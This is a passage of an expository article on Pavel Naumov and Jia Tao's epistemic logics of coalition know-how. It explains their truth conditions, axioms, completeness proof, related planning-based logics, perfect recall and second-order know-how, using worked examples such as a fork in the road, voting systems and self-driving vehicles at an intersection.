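# Pavel Naumov and Jia Tao's epistemic logics of know-how for coalitions of agents

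## Having a strategy, knowing that one exists, and knowing what it is

Epistemic logic is the study of reasoning about knowledge. In its standard form, which goes back to Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 work, an agent knows that something is true if it is true in every situation the agent cannot rule out. Logics of know-how extend this account from knowing that something is the case to knowing how to bring it about. Between 2017 and 2020, Pavel Naumov and Jia Tao built a family of such logics for coalitions, groups of agents who act together, often without full information about their situation.

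*Together We Know How to Achieve* (Naumov and Tao, 2018) introduces the subject with an example that has only one agent, *a*. She comes to a fork in a road and has to take one of the branches. According to a sign, one leads to prosperity and the other to death, but nothing shows which is which. Let p be the statement that she prospers. One of the roads does lead to prosperity, so a strategy for getting there exists (S_a p). She has read the sign, so she also knows that such a strategy exists (K_a S_a p). But she does not know whether that strategy is "left" or "right", so the know-how statement H_a p is false.

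Naumov, a logician, moved from Vassar College to Claremont McKenna College while he and Tao were developing these systems. Tao works at Lafayette College. Their first paper in the series, *Coalition Power in Epistemic Transition Systems*, appeared at the AAMAS conference on multi-agent systems in 2017. That July, Naumov and Tao (2017) announced the logic of K, S and H, without proofs, in an extended abstract of *Together We Know How to Achieve*. The full article was published in *Artificial Intelligence* in 2018. Two variants also came out that year. *Strategic Coalitions with Perfect Recall* (2017), first released as a preprint, appeared at the AAAI conference, and *Second-Order Know-How Strategies* appeared at AAMAS. Papers on imprecise measurements and on blame followed, up to 2020.

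### The model and the three truth conditions

The models are epistemic transition systems. For a fixed finite set A of agents, such a system has five parts:

- W is a set of epistemic states. An epistemic state is one complete situation the system can be in, including whatever the agents remember in it.
- ∼a is an equivalence relation on W, one for each agent *a*. It links the states that *a* cannot tell apart.
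- V is a non-empty set of choices, the same for every agent in every state.
- M is the mechanism, a set of triples (w, s, u). Here s assigns one choice to every agent in A, and u is a state to which the system may move from w when the agents choose in that way. At least one such u exists for every w and s, so the system never halts.
- π tells, for each basic statement such as p, in which states it is true.

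The mechanism may allow several next states for the same choices, so an outcome can depend on chance as well as on the agents.

A coalition C is any subset of A, including a single agent and the empty set. The coalition cannot tell state w from state v, written w ∼C v, if no member can. A coalition's knowledge in this sense is its distributed knowledge, which is what its members would know if they pooled their information. In an example from Tao and Naumov's 2018 tutorial slides, *Knowledge, Strategies, and Know-How*, Alice knows the number x, Bob knows the number y, and together they distributedly know x + y.

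A strategy of C is one choice for each member of C, for a single step. If s is a strategy of C, then w →s u means that the system can move from w to u when the members of C follow s and the other agents do anything they like. With w ⊩ φ for "φ is true in state w", the three truth conditions are:

- w ⊩ K_C φ exactly when v ⊩ φ for every state v such that w ∼C v.
- w ⊩ S_C φ exactly when there is a strategy s of C such that u ⊩ φ for every state u with w →s u.
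- w ⊩ H_C φ exactly when there is a strategy s of C such that u ⊩ φ for all states v and u with w ∼C v and v →s u.

K_C S_C φ means that in every state that coalition C cannot distinguish from the current one, some strategy guarantees φ, but the strategy may differ between states. H_C φ means that a single strategy guarantees φ in all of those states, so H_C φ implies K_C S_C φ. Philosophers make the same distinction between knowledge *de dicto* (she knows that some road or other is right) and knowledge *de re* (there is a particular road that she knows is right).

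At the fork, the agent is in one of two states, u or v, and cannot tell which. The left road leads to prosperity in u, and the right road does in v. She knows that she has a winning strategy, so K_a S_a p is true, but no single strategy wins in both states, so H_a p is false. Naumov and Tao then swap the labels on the two roads in v, which makes going left lead to prosperity from either state. She still cannot tell the states apart, but H_a p is now true. She can know how to reach prosperity without knowing which state she is in, as long as the same strategy works in both.

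### Two votes

With more than one agent, a coalition's power depends on what the others do, and an agent can have a strategy without knowing it has one. In the system that Naumov and Tao label T5, agents *a* and *b* each vote C or D, and the system takes the D-transition unless both vote C. The D-transition leads to prosperity from state u but to death from state v, where only the C-transition leads to prosperity. Agent *b* can tell the two states apart, but *a* cannot.

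Suppose the actual state is u. Agent *a* can force prosperity on her own by voting D, so S_a p is true. In v she cannot, because prosperity there takes two votes for C. For all she knows, the state is v, so she does not know that she has a strategy, and K_a S_a p is false. H_a p is false as well. Agent *b* has the same voting power in u but can tell the two states apart, so H_b p is true. In v neither agent can secure prosperity alone, but the two know how to do it as a coalition, because *b* knows which state they are in and together they have the two votes they need.

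System T6 has three voters, *a*, *b* and *c*, who choose between L and R by majority, so any two of them can decide the result. It has three starting states. In u, a majority for L brings about p, while in v and u′ a majority for R does. Agents *a* and *b* cannot tell u from v, and agents *b* and *c* cannot tell v from u′.

Let the actual state be v. The coalition {a, b} cannot distinguish v from u. It can achieve p in either state, but it must vote R in v and L in u. It therefore knows that it has a strategy but does not know what the strategy is. The coalition {b, c} has the same number of votes and cannot distinguish v from u′, but voting R achieves p in both of those states. Hence {b, c} knows how to achieve p and {a, b} does not.

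### Groups that cannot talk

The formula H for {b, c} is true whether or not the two agents ever communicate, but *b* has no reason to vote for R unless *c* tells her that the state is not u. Agent *b* cannot distinguish u from v or v from u′, and because indistinguishability is an equivalence relation, she cannot distinguish u from u′ either. She therefore considers all three states possible, and a vote for R is a mistake in u. Only *c* can rule out u. One may fairly object that a group cannot use pooled knowledge if it has no way to pool it.

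Naumov and Tao answer that different contexts call for different forms of group knowledge. They concede that distributed knowledge is sometimes not enough. In the Two Generals' Problem, two commanders must coordinate over an unreliable channel, and to have a strategy they may need common knowledge of the plan, meaning that each knows it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. When the members of a political faction meet to share everything they know, the distinction hardly matters, because distributed knowledge becomes common knowledge during the meeting. Distributed knowledge is the better notion for a panel of experts that has to develop a strategy, since the panel does best by drawing on everything its members know between them. Naumov and Tao place communication outside the scope of the article and leave common knowledge to later research.

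This is a fair defence of the definition, but it means that H_C φ is best read as a statement only about what C could do after a full and honest exchange of information. In T6, we cannot use it to predict how *b* will vote if nobody has spoken to her. The article also mentions a stricter condition, from earlier work on strategic logics, under which each member must know individually that the joint strategy s will succeed. By that standard, {b, c} does not know how to achieve p in v, because *b* considers u possible.

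Even under the stricter condition, agents can know how to win and still fail because they do not know each other's choices. Imagine two people who win a prize if they pick the same side of a coin, both of them knowing the rules. Each knows that "both heads" works, so they count as knowing how to win on either definition. But "both tails" also works, and if they cannot confer, they may pick differently. Sierra Miranda and Studer (2025), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies*, explicitly model which agents know whose strategies, who knows that they know, and so on to any depth. They prove that common knowledge of strategies is necessary for solving the binary consensus problem, in which agents have to settle on the same one of two values. Tao and Naumov had left the matter as a question in 2018, with a slide headed "Common-Know-How?" and one candidate principle for combining the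 common know-how of two coalitions.

### Predecessors

Most of these ideas are older than Naumov and Tao's work. The modality S comes from Marc Pauly's coalition logic of 2001 and 2002. In 2001, Johan van Benthem wrote about "uniform" strategies, which prescribe the same choice in states an agent cannot tell apart. Wojciech Jamroga and Wiebe van der Hoek distinguished in 2004 between knowing that one has a suitable strategy and knowing the strategy itself, and Jamroga and Thomas Ågotnes wrote in 2007 about the knowledge needed to identify a strategy and carry it out. In 2012, Ågotnes and Natasha Alechina gave a complete logic combining K and S. It did not require agents to know anything about their strategies, so it had no axioms connecting the two modalities. In an extended version, they added a second system for knowledge and know-how.

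In their 2017 AAMAS paper, Naumov and Tao studied the related problem of how a coalition can maintain a condition indefinitely. The coalition must know at every step how to continue and be able to verify that the condition still holds. In their 2018 article, they combine K, S and H in one system and use distributed knowledge throughout, whereas Ågotnes and Alechina's two systems used individual knowledge.

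### Rival definitions of knowing how

A second tradition starts from automated planning. Wang (2016), in *A logic of goal-directed knowing how*, uses a binary modality, Kh(ψ, φ), which means that the agent knows how to achieve φ given ψ. It is true when there is a finite sequence of actions that, started from any state where ψ is true, never gets stuck and always ends in a state where φ is true. In one of Wang's examples, you are somewhere on a corridor, at one of two places marked p, and want to reach a safe place. Moving up at once works from only one of them, and so does moving right twice. Moving right and then up works from both, so you know how to reach safety given p.

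In Wang's models, the condition ψ, rather than an indistinguishability relation, specifies the situations the plan has to cover. Kh(ψ, φ) is therefore true in every state of a model or in none, whatever the agent's actual situation. Wang wants this because we say that a pianist with a broken arm still knows how to play. Under H, he does not know how, because no choice open to him now produces music. The two notions have different uses, and H is more useful for deciding what a group could have done at a particular moment.

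In *Strategically Knowing How* (2017), Fervari, Herzig and colleagues bring the planning tradition closer to Naumov and Tao by adding K, tying know-how to the agent's current uncertainty, and letting plans branch on what the agent learns. In their example, a doctor wants to cure a patient's pain but does not know whether the patient has a certain allergy. Without the allergy, pills will work and surgery is not an option; with it, surgery is sure to work and pills may fail. If no test is available, the doctor knows that a cure exists but not which treatment it is. If there is a test, the doctor knows how to cure the pain, by testing first and then operating or prescribing pills. No single action cures the patient in both cases, so H is false at the outset even with the test. But the nested statement HH is true, because the doctor knows how to reach a state in which he will know how to cure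 the pain. Nesting H can express a plan with a fixed number of steps, whereas Kh covers plans whose length is not fixed in advance.

Both traditions respond to the same criticism, which Areces, Fervari and colleagues (2021) report in *Uncertainty-Based Semantics for Multi-Agent Knowing How Logics* as the main one made of earlier proposals. The criticism is that simply combining operators for ability and knowing-that does not yield a natural notion of knowing how. Putting K in front of an ability operator gives K_C S_C φ, which is true at the fork. H avoids the problem because it is a separate modality, which requires a single strategy that works in every state the coalition considers possible.

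A harder version of the complaint still applies, because an agent may have a good plan available and be unable to tell it from a bad one. Areces and colleagues give the example of a baker who can beat, fold, whip and so on, but does not realise that the methods sometimes give different results. They therefore let agents confuse plans as well as states. In Naumov and Tao's models, agents can be uncertain only about the state, and an agent counts as knowing how as soon as one strategy works in all the states she cannot distinguish, even if she has never worked out that it does.

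Two cases discussed in Cath's survey *Knowing How* (2019) raise the same issue. Susie reliably annoys Joe whenever she tries. She believes that her smoking annoys him, but it is actually the way she taps the cigarette packet each time she smokes. Most commentators deny that she knows how to annoy him. On the most natural way of modelling the case, H is true of her, since lighting up succeeds in every state she considers possible. In the converse case, Stephanie has never touched a violin but can point at a player and know that *that* is a way to play it. H is false of her, which matches intuition, because nothing she can actually do amounts to playing. H therefore captures whether an agent has a course of action that is reliable relative to her information, but not whether she understands why it works.

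The two traditions have since begun to merge. Li and Wang's *Knowing How to Plan* (2021) still described a trade-off. Its framework had several agents and much more general plans than Naumov and Tao's single joint step, but no modality for what a group knows how to do. Liu and Wang's *Distributed Knowing How* (2025) adds one. A group knows how to achieve φ if its pooled knowledge guarantees that some multi-step strategy, built from the actions of its members and subgroups, will end with φ true. If one researcher can prove a lemma and another can derive the theorem from it, they count as jointly knowing how to prove the theorem. Some actions, such as getting a heavy couch around a corner, can be performed only by the group as a whole.

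| Formula | Who knows | Plan | Where the plan has to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| H_C φ | A coalition, by pooling | One joint step | In all states C cannot tell from the actual one, whatever outsiders do |
| Kh(ψ, φ) | One agent | A fixed sequence of steps | In all states where ψ is true |
| Kh φ | One agent | Several steps, with branches | In all states the agent cannot tell from the actual one |
| Kh_G φ | A group, by pooling | Several steps, with branches | In all states G cannot tell from the actual one |

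In Naumov and Tao's logic, if one coalition knows how to make "φ implies ψ" true and another, with no members in common, knows how to make φ true, then together they know how to make ψ true. The principle holds because both coalitions act in the same single step, so both results hold in the same next state. Liu and Wang point out that it fails once plans can take several steps.

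## The axioms for knowledge, strategies and know-how, and why they are complete

The principle that two separate coalitions can combine their know-how is one of eleven axioms in *Together We Know How to Achieve*. An axiom system is a short list of formulas and rules from which one can derive further formulas. Naumov and Tao prove that their system for K, S and H is sound, meaning that every derivable formula is true in every state of every epistemic transition system. They also prove that it is complete, meaning that every formula true in all of those states can be derived.

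The system includes the tautologies of propositional logic, such as "p or not p", as axioms. In the table, ∅ is the coalition with no members and ⊥ is a contradiction.

| Axiom | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | K_C φ → φ | Whatever a coalition knows is true |
| Negative Introspection | ¬K_C φ → K_C ¬K_C φ | A coalition that does not know something knows that it does not |
| Distributivity | K_C(φ → ψ) → (K_C φ → K_C ψ) | A coalition knows what follows from its knowledge |
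| Monotonicity | K_C φ → K_D φ, if C ⊆ D | A larger coalition knows at least as much |
| Cooperation | S_C(φ → ψ) → (S_D φ → S_{C∪D} ψ), if C ∩ D = ∅ | Separate coalitions can combine their strategies |
| Strategic Negative Introspection | ¬H_C φ → K_C ¬H_C φ | A coalition that does not know how knows that it does not |
| Epistemic Cooperation | H_C(φ → ψ) → (H_D φ → H_{C∪D} ψ), if C ∩ D = ∅ | Separate coalitions can combine their know-how |
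| Strategic Truth | H_C φ → S_C φ | A coalition that knows how has a strategy |
| Epistemic Determinicity | H_C(φ → ψ) → (K_C S_∅ φ → H_C ψ) | A coalition can rely on what it knows to be unavoidable |
| Empty Coalition | K_∅ φ → H_∅ φ | What is true in every state needs nobody's help |
| Nontermination | ¬S_C ⊥ | No coalition can bring about a contradiction |

There are three rules of inference. Modus Ponens derives ψ from φ and φ → ψ. Necessitation derives K_C φ from φ, and Strategic Necessitation derives H_C φ from φ. The last two apply only to theorems, not to assumptions, because an assumption, such as that it is raining, may be true without anyone knowing it. A theorem is true in every state, including all the states a coalition considers possible and whatever state comes next. The modality S needs no separate rule, because S_C φ follows from H_C φ by Strategic Truth.

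### The simpler axioms

The four axioms for K make up S5, the standard logic of distributed knowledge. Truth holds because the actual state is always among those the coalition cannot rule out. Distributivity holds because if φ → ψ and φ are true in all of those states, then so is ψ. Negative Introspection holds because indistinguishability is an equivalence relation. If C cannot tell w from v, it considers the same states possible in both, so if it does not know φ in w, it does not know φ in v either. Monotonicity holds because extra members can only help a coalition tell states apart.

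Strategic Truth has the same justification as Truth, since the actual state is one of the states in which a know-how strategy must work. Nontermination holds because there is always a next state, and a contradiction is not true in any state.

The Empty Coalition axiom holds because the empty coalition has no members who could tell two states apart. K_∅ φ therefore means that φ is true in every state of the system, so φ will also be true in the next state, whatever anyone does.

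### Combining strategies

The Cooperation axiom comes from Pauly's coalition logic. It holds because if C and D each follow their own strategy in the same step, the next state satisfies both φ → ψ and φ, and therefore ψ.

Epistemic Cooperation needs a further argument because the combined strategy has to work in every state that C ∪ D cannot distinguish from the actual one. Neither C nor D alone can distinguish any of those states from the actual one, since C ∪ D can distinguish everything that either can. C's strategy and D's strategy therefore both work in all of them.

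The coalitions must be disjoint because an agent who belonged to both might have to make two different choices at once. Suppose an agent *a* knows exactly where she is and can go left, to a state where only p is true, or right, to a state where only q is true. She knows how to achieve p and how to achieve q, but H_a(p ∧ q) is false because neither choice leads to both. Without the restriction, the axiom with C = D = {a} would make it true, because going left makes q false, which guarantees q → (p ∧ q), and going right guarantees q. Fervari, Velázquez-Quesada and Wang (2021), in *Bisimulations for Knowing How Logics*, give the example that you may know how to get drunk and how to prove a theorem, but not how to prove the theorem while drunk.

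The restricted axiom gives H its own monotonicity law. If C is part of D, the remaining members of D trivially know how to make φ → φ true, and combining this with H_C φ gives H_D φ. It also follows that two disjoint coalitions can never know how to achieve opposite results. If C knew how to make φ true and D knew how to make it false, together they would know how to achieve ⊥. By Strategic Truth they would then have a strategy for ⊥, which Nontermination excludes.

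### Knowing that one knows how

Whether H_C φ is true depends only on the set of states that C cannot distinguish from the actual one. This set is the same whichever of its members is the actual state, so H_C φ is true in all of them or in none. This justifies Strategic Negative Introspection. For example, the agent at the fork in the road knows that she does not know how to reach prosperity.

The positive counterpart, H_C φ → K_C H_C φ, is not on the list because Naumov and Tao derive it from the other axioms:

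1. Strategic Negative Introspection gives ¬H_C φ → K_C ¬H_C φ.
2. By contraposition, ¬K_C ¬H_C φ → H_C φ.
3. Since line 2 is a theorem, Necessitation gives K_C(¬K_C ¬H_C φ → H_C φ).
4. Distributivity turns this into K_C ¬K_C ¬H_C φ → K_C H_C φ.
5. Truth gives K_C ¬H_C φ → ¬H_C φ, and by contraposition H_C φ → ¬K_C ¬H_C φ.
6. Negative Introspection gives ¬K_C ¬H_C φ → K_C ¬K_C ¬H_C φ.
7. Lines 5, 6 and 4 form a chain from H_C φ to K_C H_C φ.

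In words, because knowledge is always true, a coalition that knows how to achieve φ cannot know that it lacks this know-how. It is aware that it does not know this. It also knows that if it lacked the know-how, it would know so, and it can therefore conclude that it has the know-how. Since C knows that it knows how, it also knows that a strategy exists. This gives H_C φ → K_C S_C φ, which the definitions already suggested.

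Both introspection principles are idealisations. A student may have all the information she needs to solve a problem but doubt that she can. In this logic, she knows how to solve it and knows that she knows how. The principles are plausible as claims about what a coalition's information implies, but not about how confident its members are.

### Outcomes that nobody can prevent

Understanding Epistemic Determinicity requires understanding S_∅ φ, which means that φ is unavoidable. The empty coalition has exactly one strategy, which prescribes nothing to anybody, so S_∅ φ is true when every possible next state satisfies φ.

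In system T8, agents *a* and *b* vote C or D, but their votes make no difference. From state v, the system always moves to a state where p is true. Agent *a* cannot tell v from a state u, and *b* cannot tell v from a state u′. Since p is not guaranteed from u or u′, neither agent alone knows in v that p is unavoidable. By pooling their knowledge, they can rule out both u and u′, so K_{a,b} S_∅ p is true in v. Any pair of votes will do, so together they know how to achieve p even though they cannot influence the outcome.

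The general principle is K_C S_∅ φ → H_C φ. The axiom is stronger, because the coalition can still use its choices for something else. If it knows that φ is unavoidable and knows how to achieve ψ, then it knows how to achieve φ ∧ ψ. Naumov and Tao express this using only implication. Epistemic Cooperation with the empty coalition does not cover this case, because H_∅ φ requires φ to be unavoidable from every state in the system, while K_C S_∅ φ requires this only in the states that C considers possible. Neither of Ågotnes and Alechina's two earlier systems could express this axiom, which needs K, S and H in one formula.

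Under this principle, anyone who knows that the sun will rise also knows how to make it rise, although in ordinary English nobody knows how to do that. The formula H_C φ ∧ ¬S_∅ φ expresses a narrower notion of know-how by adding that φ was not bound to happen anyway.

### How the completeness proof works

One proves soundness by checking each axiom and rule. Completeness requires showing that any formula φ with no derivation is false in some state of some system. Since nothing else is given about φ, the proof has to construct such a system out of formulas.

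A set of formulas is consistent if no contradiction follows from it. A consistent set is maximal if adding any other formula would make it inconsistent. A maximal consistent set contains either ψ or ¬ψ for every formula ψ, so it fully describes a state. If φ has no derivation, the set {¬φ} is consistent, and we can extend it to a maximal consistent set X₀. The proof then starts from X₀ and builds a system in which each state has its own maximal consistent set. The aim is for a formula to be true in a state exactly when it belongs to that state's set. Then φ is false in the starting state, because ¬φ belongs to X₀.

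Most of the proof deals with negated formulas, which need other states to make them true. If ¬K_C ψ belongs to a state w, then ψ must be false in some state that C cannot distinguish from w. That state's set of formulas must contain ¬ψ and everything that C knows in w. These formulas are consistent, since otherwise C's knowledge would imply ψ, and K_C ψ would belong to w.

If ¬S_C ψ belongs to w, then for every strategy of C there must be a possible next state where ψ is false. That state must also contain the goals that smaller groups within C achieve by their part of the strategy. Such a state exists because, if those goals together implied ψ, C would have a strategy for ψ by Cooperation, contradicting ¬S_C ψ.

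The case of ¬H_C ψ is harder because each strategy requires two new states, a state w′ that C cannot tell from w and a state w″ where ψ is false and to which the system can move from w′ when C follows the strategy. One cannot simply pick w′ first, because what C knows in w leaves many formulas undecided. If the set for w′ happened to include S_∅ ψ, then ψ would be unavoidable there and no suitable w″ could exist.

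Naumov and Tao therefore build the two sets together. They call a pair of sets (X, Y) in harmony if X does not imply S_∅ ¬⋀Y′ for any finite subset Y′ of Y, where ⋀Y′ is the conjunction of the formulas in Y′. In other words, X never rules out that the formulas in Y′ are all true in the next state.

In the starting pair, X contains everything that C knows in w, and Y contains ¬ψ and every goal that some subgroup of C knows how to achieve and all its members choose to pursue under the given strategy. If this pair were not in harmony, C would know in w that some finite set Y′ of formulas from Y cannot all come true. Each agent pursues only one goal at a time, so the subgroups pursuing different goals are disjoint. Epistemic Cooperation therefore applies, and C would know how to make all the goals in Y′ true at once. When those goals are all true, Y′ can fail only if ψ is true, so C would know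 how to make ¬⋀Y′ → ψ true. Since C would also know that ¬⋀Y′ is unavoidable, it would know how to achieve ψ by Epistemic Determinicity, which contradicts ¬H_C ψ.

Naumov and Tao then enlarge the pair by going through all formulas one by one and, for each formula φ, adding either ¬S_∅ φ to X or φ to Y. They prove that at least one of these additions always preserves harmony. The resulting pair is in complete harmony, meaning that every formula is either avoidable according to X or a member of Y. They extend X and Y to maximal consistent sets w′ and w″, so every formula that is unavoidable in w′ is true in w″.

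Distributed knowledge creates a separate problem, because two maximal consistent sets can agree on everything that *a* knows and everything that *b* knows but differ on what the two know together. As *Knowledge and Blameworthiness* (2018) explains, the completeness proofs of several know-how logics avoid this by using the nodes of a tree as states instead of the sets. Each edge is labelled with a coalition, and agent *a* cannot distinguish two nodes if she belongs to every coalition on the path between them. A tree has only one path between any two nodes, so if neither *a* nor *b* can tell two nodes apart, both agents belong to every coalition on that path, and their joint knowledge is the same at both nodes.

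In this artificial system, the agents' choices determine the next state. Each agent votes for a formula and names a state as a "key", a guess at the current state. If S_C φ belongs to the current state, φ comes true when all members of C vote for it and name the right state. If H_C φ belongs to it, their votes are enough, whatever keys they use. This reproduces the difference between having a strategy and knowing it, because agents who cannot tell two states apart cannot reliably choose the right key. A strategy fails in w′ only if no member of C has named w′ by luck. If C has n members, the tree therefore contains n + 1 copies of w′, so at least one copy matches nobody's key.

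The same proof works for an infinite set of assumptions, which gives a result known as strong completeness. Completeness depends on the class of models, however. If the agents' choices always determined the next state, S_A φ ∨ S_A ¬φ would be a law for the coalition A of all agents. It is not a law here, because the same choices may lead to different next states.

### Decidability, complexity and expressive power

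Completeness guarantees that every valid formula has a derivation, but it gives no procedure for deciding whether a formula is valid. A computer could search for a derivation by listing them all, but the search would end only if the formula were valid. The model from the completeness proof does not help, because it is infinite. For the same reason, the theorem puts no bound on the time or memory needed to decide validity. Naumov and Tao left computational complexity and automated reasoning for future work. Li (2023) points out in *Tableaux for the Logic of Strategically Knowing How* that their papers on perfect recall, uncertainty and second-order know-how do not cover complexity either.

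For related logics, there are answers to the satisfiability question, which asks whether a formula is true in at least one state of some model. (A formula is valid exactly when its negation is not satisfiable.)

- Ågotnes and Alechina, in *Coalition logic with individual, distributed and common knowledge*, determine the complexity of satisfiability for three logics that combine coalition power with knowledge.
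- Li treats know-how through branching plans, for individual agents only. The method is a tableau, which tries to build a model for the formula and abandons each branch that runs into a contradiction. The problem is PSPACE-complete: it needs an amount of memory that grows at most polynomially with the length of the formula, and it is as hard as any problem of that kind.
- Areces, Cassano and colleagues (2023), in *How Easy it is to Know How*, study a logic of fixed sequences of actions, without K. They place satisfiability in Σ₂ᵖ, a class contained in PSPACE.

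A derivation of H_C φ does not identify the strategy either, since the formula means only that one exists. Finding it requires examining a particular system. If the system is finite and its mechanism lists every combination of choices, one can try each joint choice of C in all the states that C cannot rule out. The search is harder in Liu and Wang's logic of distributed knowing how, which has multi-step plans and subgroup actions. Wang and de Haan (2026), in *The Model Checking Problem for Distributed Knowing How is Δ₂ᵖ-Complete*, give an algorithm that works backwards from the goal, repeatedly adding sets of indistinguishable states from which some joint action is sure to lead to a state already covered. Because the number of possible joint actions can be very large, the algorithm uses an oracle for NP problems to determine whether a suitable one exists. With this oracle it runs in polynomial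 time, and Wang and de Haan prove that the problem is as hard as any problem solvable in this way.

Fervari and colleagues study which differences between models the formulas can express. They use bisimulation, which matches the states of two models. Matched states must agree on the basic statements, and each state that the agent considers possible on one side must have a match on the other. Know-how adds a condition. If an action in one model leads from all the states the agent considers possible to a set U of outcomes, the other model must have an action, usable in all the corresponding states, whose outcomes all have matches in U. This condition must also hold in the opposite direction. The actions can have different names because the formulas never mention actions. For a single-agent version of Naumov and Tao's logic, matched states satisfy the same formulas about K and H. In finite models,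 states that satisfy the same formulas can always be matched in this way.

Fervari and colleagues use this to compare H with know-how based on plans of any length, and find that neither is more expressive than the other. H p can distinguish a state one step away from p from a state two steps away, but a formula about plans of any length cannot, since the agent knows how to reach p in both cases. Conversely, a formula with k nested modalities can describe at most the next k steps, so it cannot distinguish the starting points of two chains of states longer than k steps when only one chain ends in p. Therefore, no formula built from K, S and H can express that an agent knows how to reach p, however many steps it takes.

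## Know-how with memory, about another group's strategy, and with imprecise information

Nested formulas such as H_a H_a p describe plans of several steps, and whether an agent can carry out such a plan depends on what she remembers between steps. In the logic of K, S and H, she remembers only what her current epistemic state records. Naumov and Tao developed a system for agents who remember everything, and two more that drop other assumptions of the original. One lets the coalition that knows a strategy differ from the coalition that acts on it. The other uses degrees of precision in place of a yes-or-no distinction between states an agent can and cannot tell apart.

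### Agents who remember

In *Together We Know How to Achieve*, Naumov and Tao illustrate forgetting with system T3, which adds a starting state s before the fork in the road. From s, going left takes the agent to u, where the left road leads to prosperity, and going right takes her to v, where the right road does. As before, she cannot tell u from v.

She can plan to go left, conclude that she is in u, and go left again, but this works only if she remembers her first turn when she reaches the fork. If she does not, she knows no more there than in the original example, so H_a H_a p is false in s. She does know how to reach a state in which some strategy leads to prosperity, so H_a S_a p is true.

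Longer plans alone do not solve the problem. In Liu and Wang's logic, a plan assigns an action to each set of states that the group cannot tell apart, and an execution may continue from any state in the set. The plan must therefore allow for both u and v after the first left turn in T3, and no choice of road is safe in both.

In *Strategic Coalitions with Perfect Recall*, formulas are true or false at histories instead of states. A history (w₀, s₁, w₁, …, sₙ, wₙ) lists the states the system has passed through and the choices that all agents made at each step. An agent cannot distinguish two histories if they have the same length, her own choices in them are the same, and at each step she cannot tell their states apart. She does not see the other agents' choices, although she may be able to infer them from the states that follow. A coalition cannot distinguish two histories if none of its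 members can. The truth conditions are:

- h ⊩ K_C φ exactly when h′ ⊩ φ for every history h′ that C cannot distinguish from h.
- h ⊩ H_C φ exactly when C has a strategy s with the following property: if C follows s for one step after any history that it cannot distinguish from h, then φ is true at the resulting history.

These are the old definitions with histories in place of states. The old axioms for K and H remain true because we can think of each history as a state in a larger epistemic transition system. The new system does not include S.

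The article's main example has one agent and six states: w₀, w₁, w₂ and their counterparts w₀′, w₁′, w₂′. The agent cannot tell any state from its counterpart, and p is true only in w₂. At each step she gives the instruction 0 or 1. To reach w₂, she needs 0 from w₁ and 1 from w₁′. If the system starts in w₁, she does not know how to achieve p, because she cannot tell which instruction she needs.

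Now suppose it starts in w₀. Instruction 1 leads to w₁ from both w₀ and w₀′, so after giving that instruction she knows she is in w₁, although w₁ and w₁′ look the same to her. She can then give instruction 0 and reach w₂. So H_a H_a p is true at the start, even though she never finds out whether she started in w₀ or w₀′.

When she arrives in w₂ by this route, she also knows that p is true. If she had started in w₁ and happened to choose 0, she would have reached the same state without knowing that p is true, because for all she knew she had gone from w₁′ to w₂′. The knowledge of an agent with perfect recall therefore depends on how she reached the current state.

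The system needs only one axiom specific to memory, called Perfect Recall:

H_D φ → H_D K_C φ, if D ⊆ C and C is not empty.

If D is part of C and knows how to achieve φ, then D knows how to bring it about that C knows φ. Suppose that D has just followed its know-how strategy, and consider any history that C cannot rule out. The members of C remember their own choices, including those of D's members, so D followed the same strategy in that history. They also remember what they could observe earlier, so D could not have distinguished the situation before the step in that history from the real one. The strategy works in every such situation, so φ is true in every history that C considers possible.

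The axiom is false for forgetful agents. In T3, let q be true in u but not in v. In s, the agent knows how to achieve q by going left, so H_a q is true. But when she gets to u she will not know that q is true, so H_a K_a q is false. If we give her perfect recall, she remembers turning left, and H_a q, H_a K_a q and H_a H_a p are all true.

A forgetful agent can even know how to make q true without knowing afterwards that q is true, as in state s, where H_a(q ∧ ¬K_a q) holds. This is impossible with perfect recall, because by the axiom she would know how to reach a state in which she knows both q and that she does not know q, which is a contradiction.

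C must have at least one member because the empty coalition has no memory and cannot distinguish histories of different lengths. D may be empty. H_∅ φ then means that φ is true after any step from any history, so an agent who remembers that a step has taken place can infer φ.

Memory makes the completeness proof harder because showing that C does not know φ now requires both a state where φ is false and a complete past for that state that C cannot distinguish from the actual one. The proof constructs this past backwards from the last state and uses the Perfect Recall axiom to show that a suitable earlier state always exists.

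### Knowing how another group can succeed

Naumov and Tao (2018), in *Second-Order Know-How Strategies*, separate the coalition that knows a strategy from the coalition that carries it out. The formula H_C^D φ means that C knows how D can achieve φ:

w ⊩ H_C^D φ exactly when there is a strategy s of D such that u ⊩ φ for all states v and u with w ∼C v and v →s u.

The subscript stands for the coalition that knows and the superscript for the coalition that acts. If the two coalitions are the same, the formula means the same as H_C φ. Naumov and Tao give the examples of a teacher who knows how a student can succeed and campaign advisers who know how a party can win an election.

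Their main example is a traffic situation. A self-driving truck, *b*, is about to cross an intersection behind a self-driving car, *a*. The driver of another car, *d*, has not noticed a stop sign. If nobody changes speed, *d* will hit the rear half of the truck. If the truck slows down, *d* will hit the front half. If only the truck speeds up, it will run into *a*. The vehicles can avoid a collision only if *a* and *b* both accelerate, but buildings prevent them from seeing *d*. A third self-driving car, *c*, can see that *d* is not slowing down.

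Coalition {a, b} has a strategy but does not know what it is. It cannot distinguish the actual state from one in which *d* is closer to the intersection. In that state, accelerating would cause a crash, and the truck should slow down while *a* keeps its speed. Car *c* can distinguish these two states. The states that *c* cannot rule out differ in other ways, such as the traffic on nearby streets, and accelerating works in all of them. So H_c^{a,b} ("no collision") is true, even though *c* can do nothing to prevent the crash except share its information. Naumov and Tao later used the same idea to define a duty to warn.

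Second-order know-how differs from knowing that somebody else knows how, which is written K_C H_D φ. At the intersection, *c* knows how *a* and *b* can avoid the collision, but *c* cannot know that they know how, because *a* and *b* do not know how to avoid it.

The voting system T6 is a case in the other direction. Suppose the actual state is v, which *a* cannot tell from u. In v, *b* and *c* jointly know they can achieve p by voting R. In u, they would jointly know they can achieve it by voting L, because *c* can tell u from the other states. Agent *a* therefore knows that *b* and *c* know how to achieve p, but does not know which vote they need, so K_a H_{b,c} p is true and H_a^{b,c} p is false. A patient is in a similar position if she knows that her doctor knows how to cure her but does not know what the treatment is.

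The Cooperation axiom now has separate places for the coalitions that know and the coalitions that act:

H_{C₁}^{D₁}(φ → ψ) → (H_{C₂}^{D₂} φ → H_{C₁∪C₂}^{D₁∪D₂} ψ), if D₁ ∩ D₂ = ∅.

Only the acting coalitions have to be disjoint, since an agent can contribute the same information to two plans.

The new axiom is Knowledge of Unavoidability:

K_A H_B^∅ φ → H_A^∅ φ.

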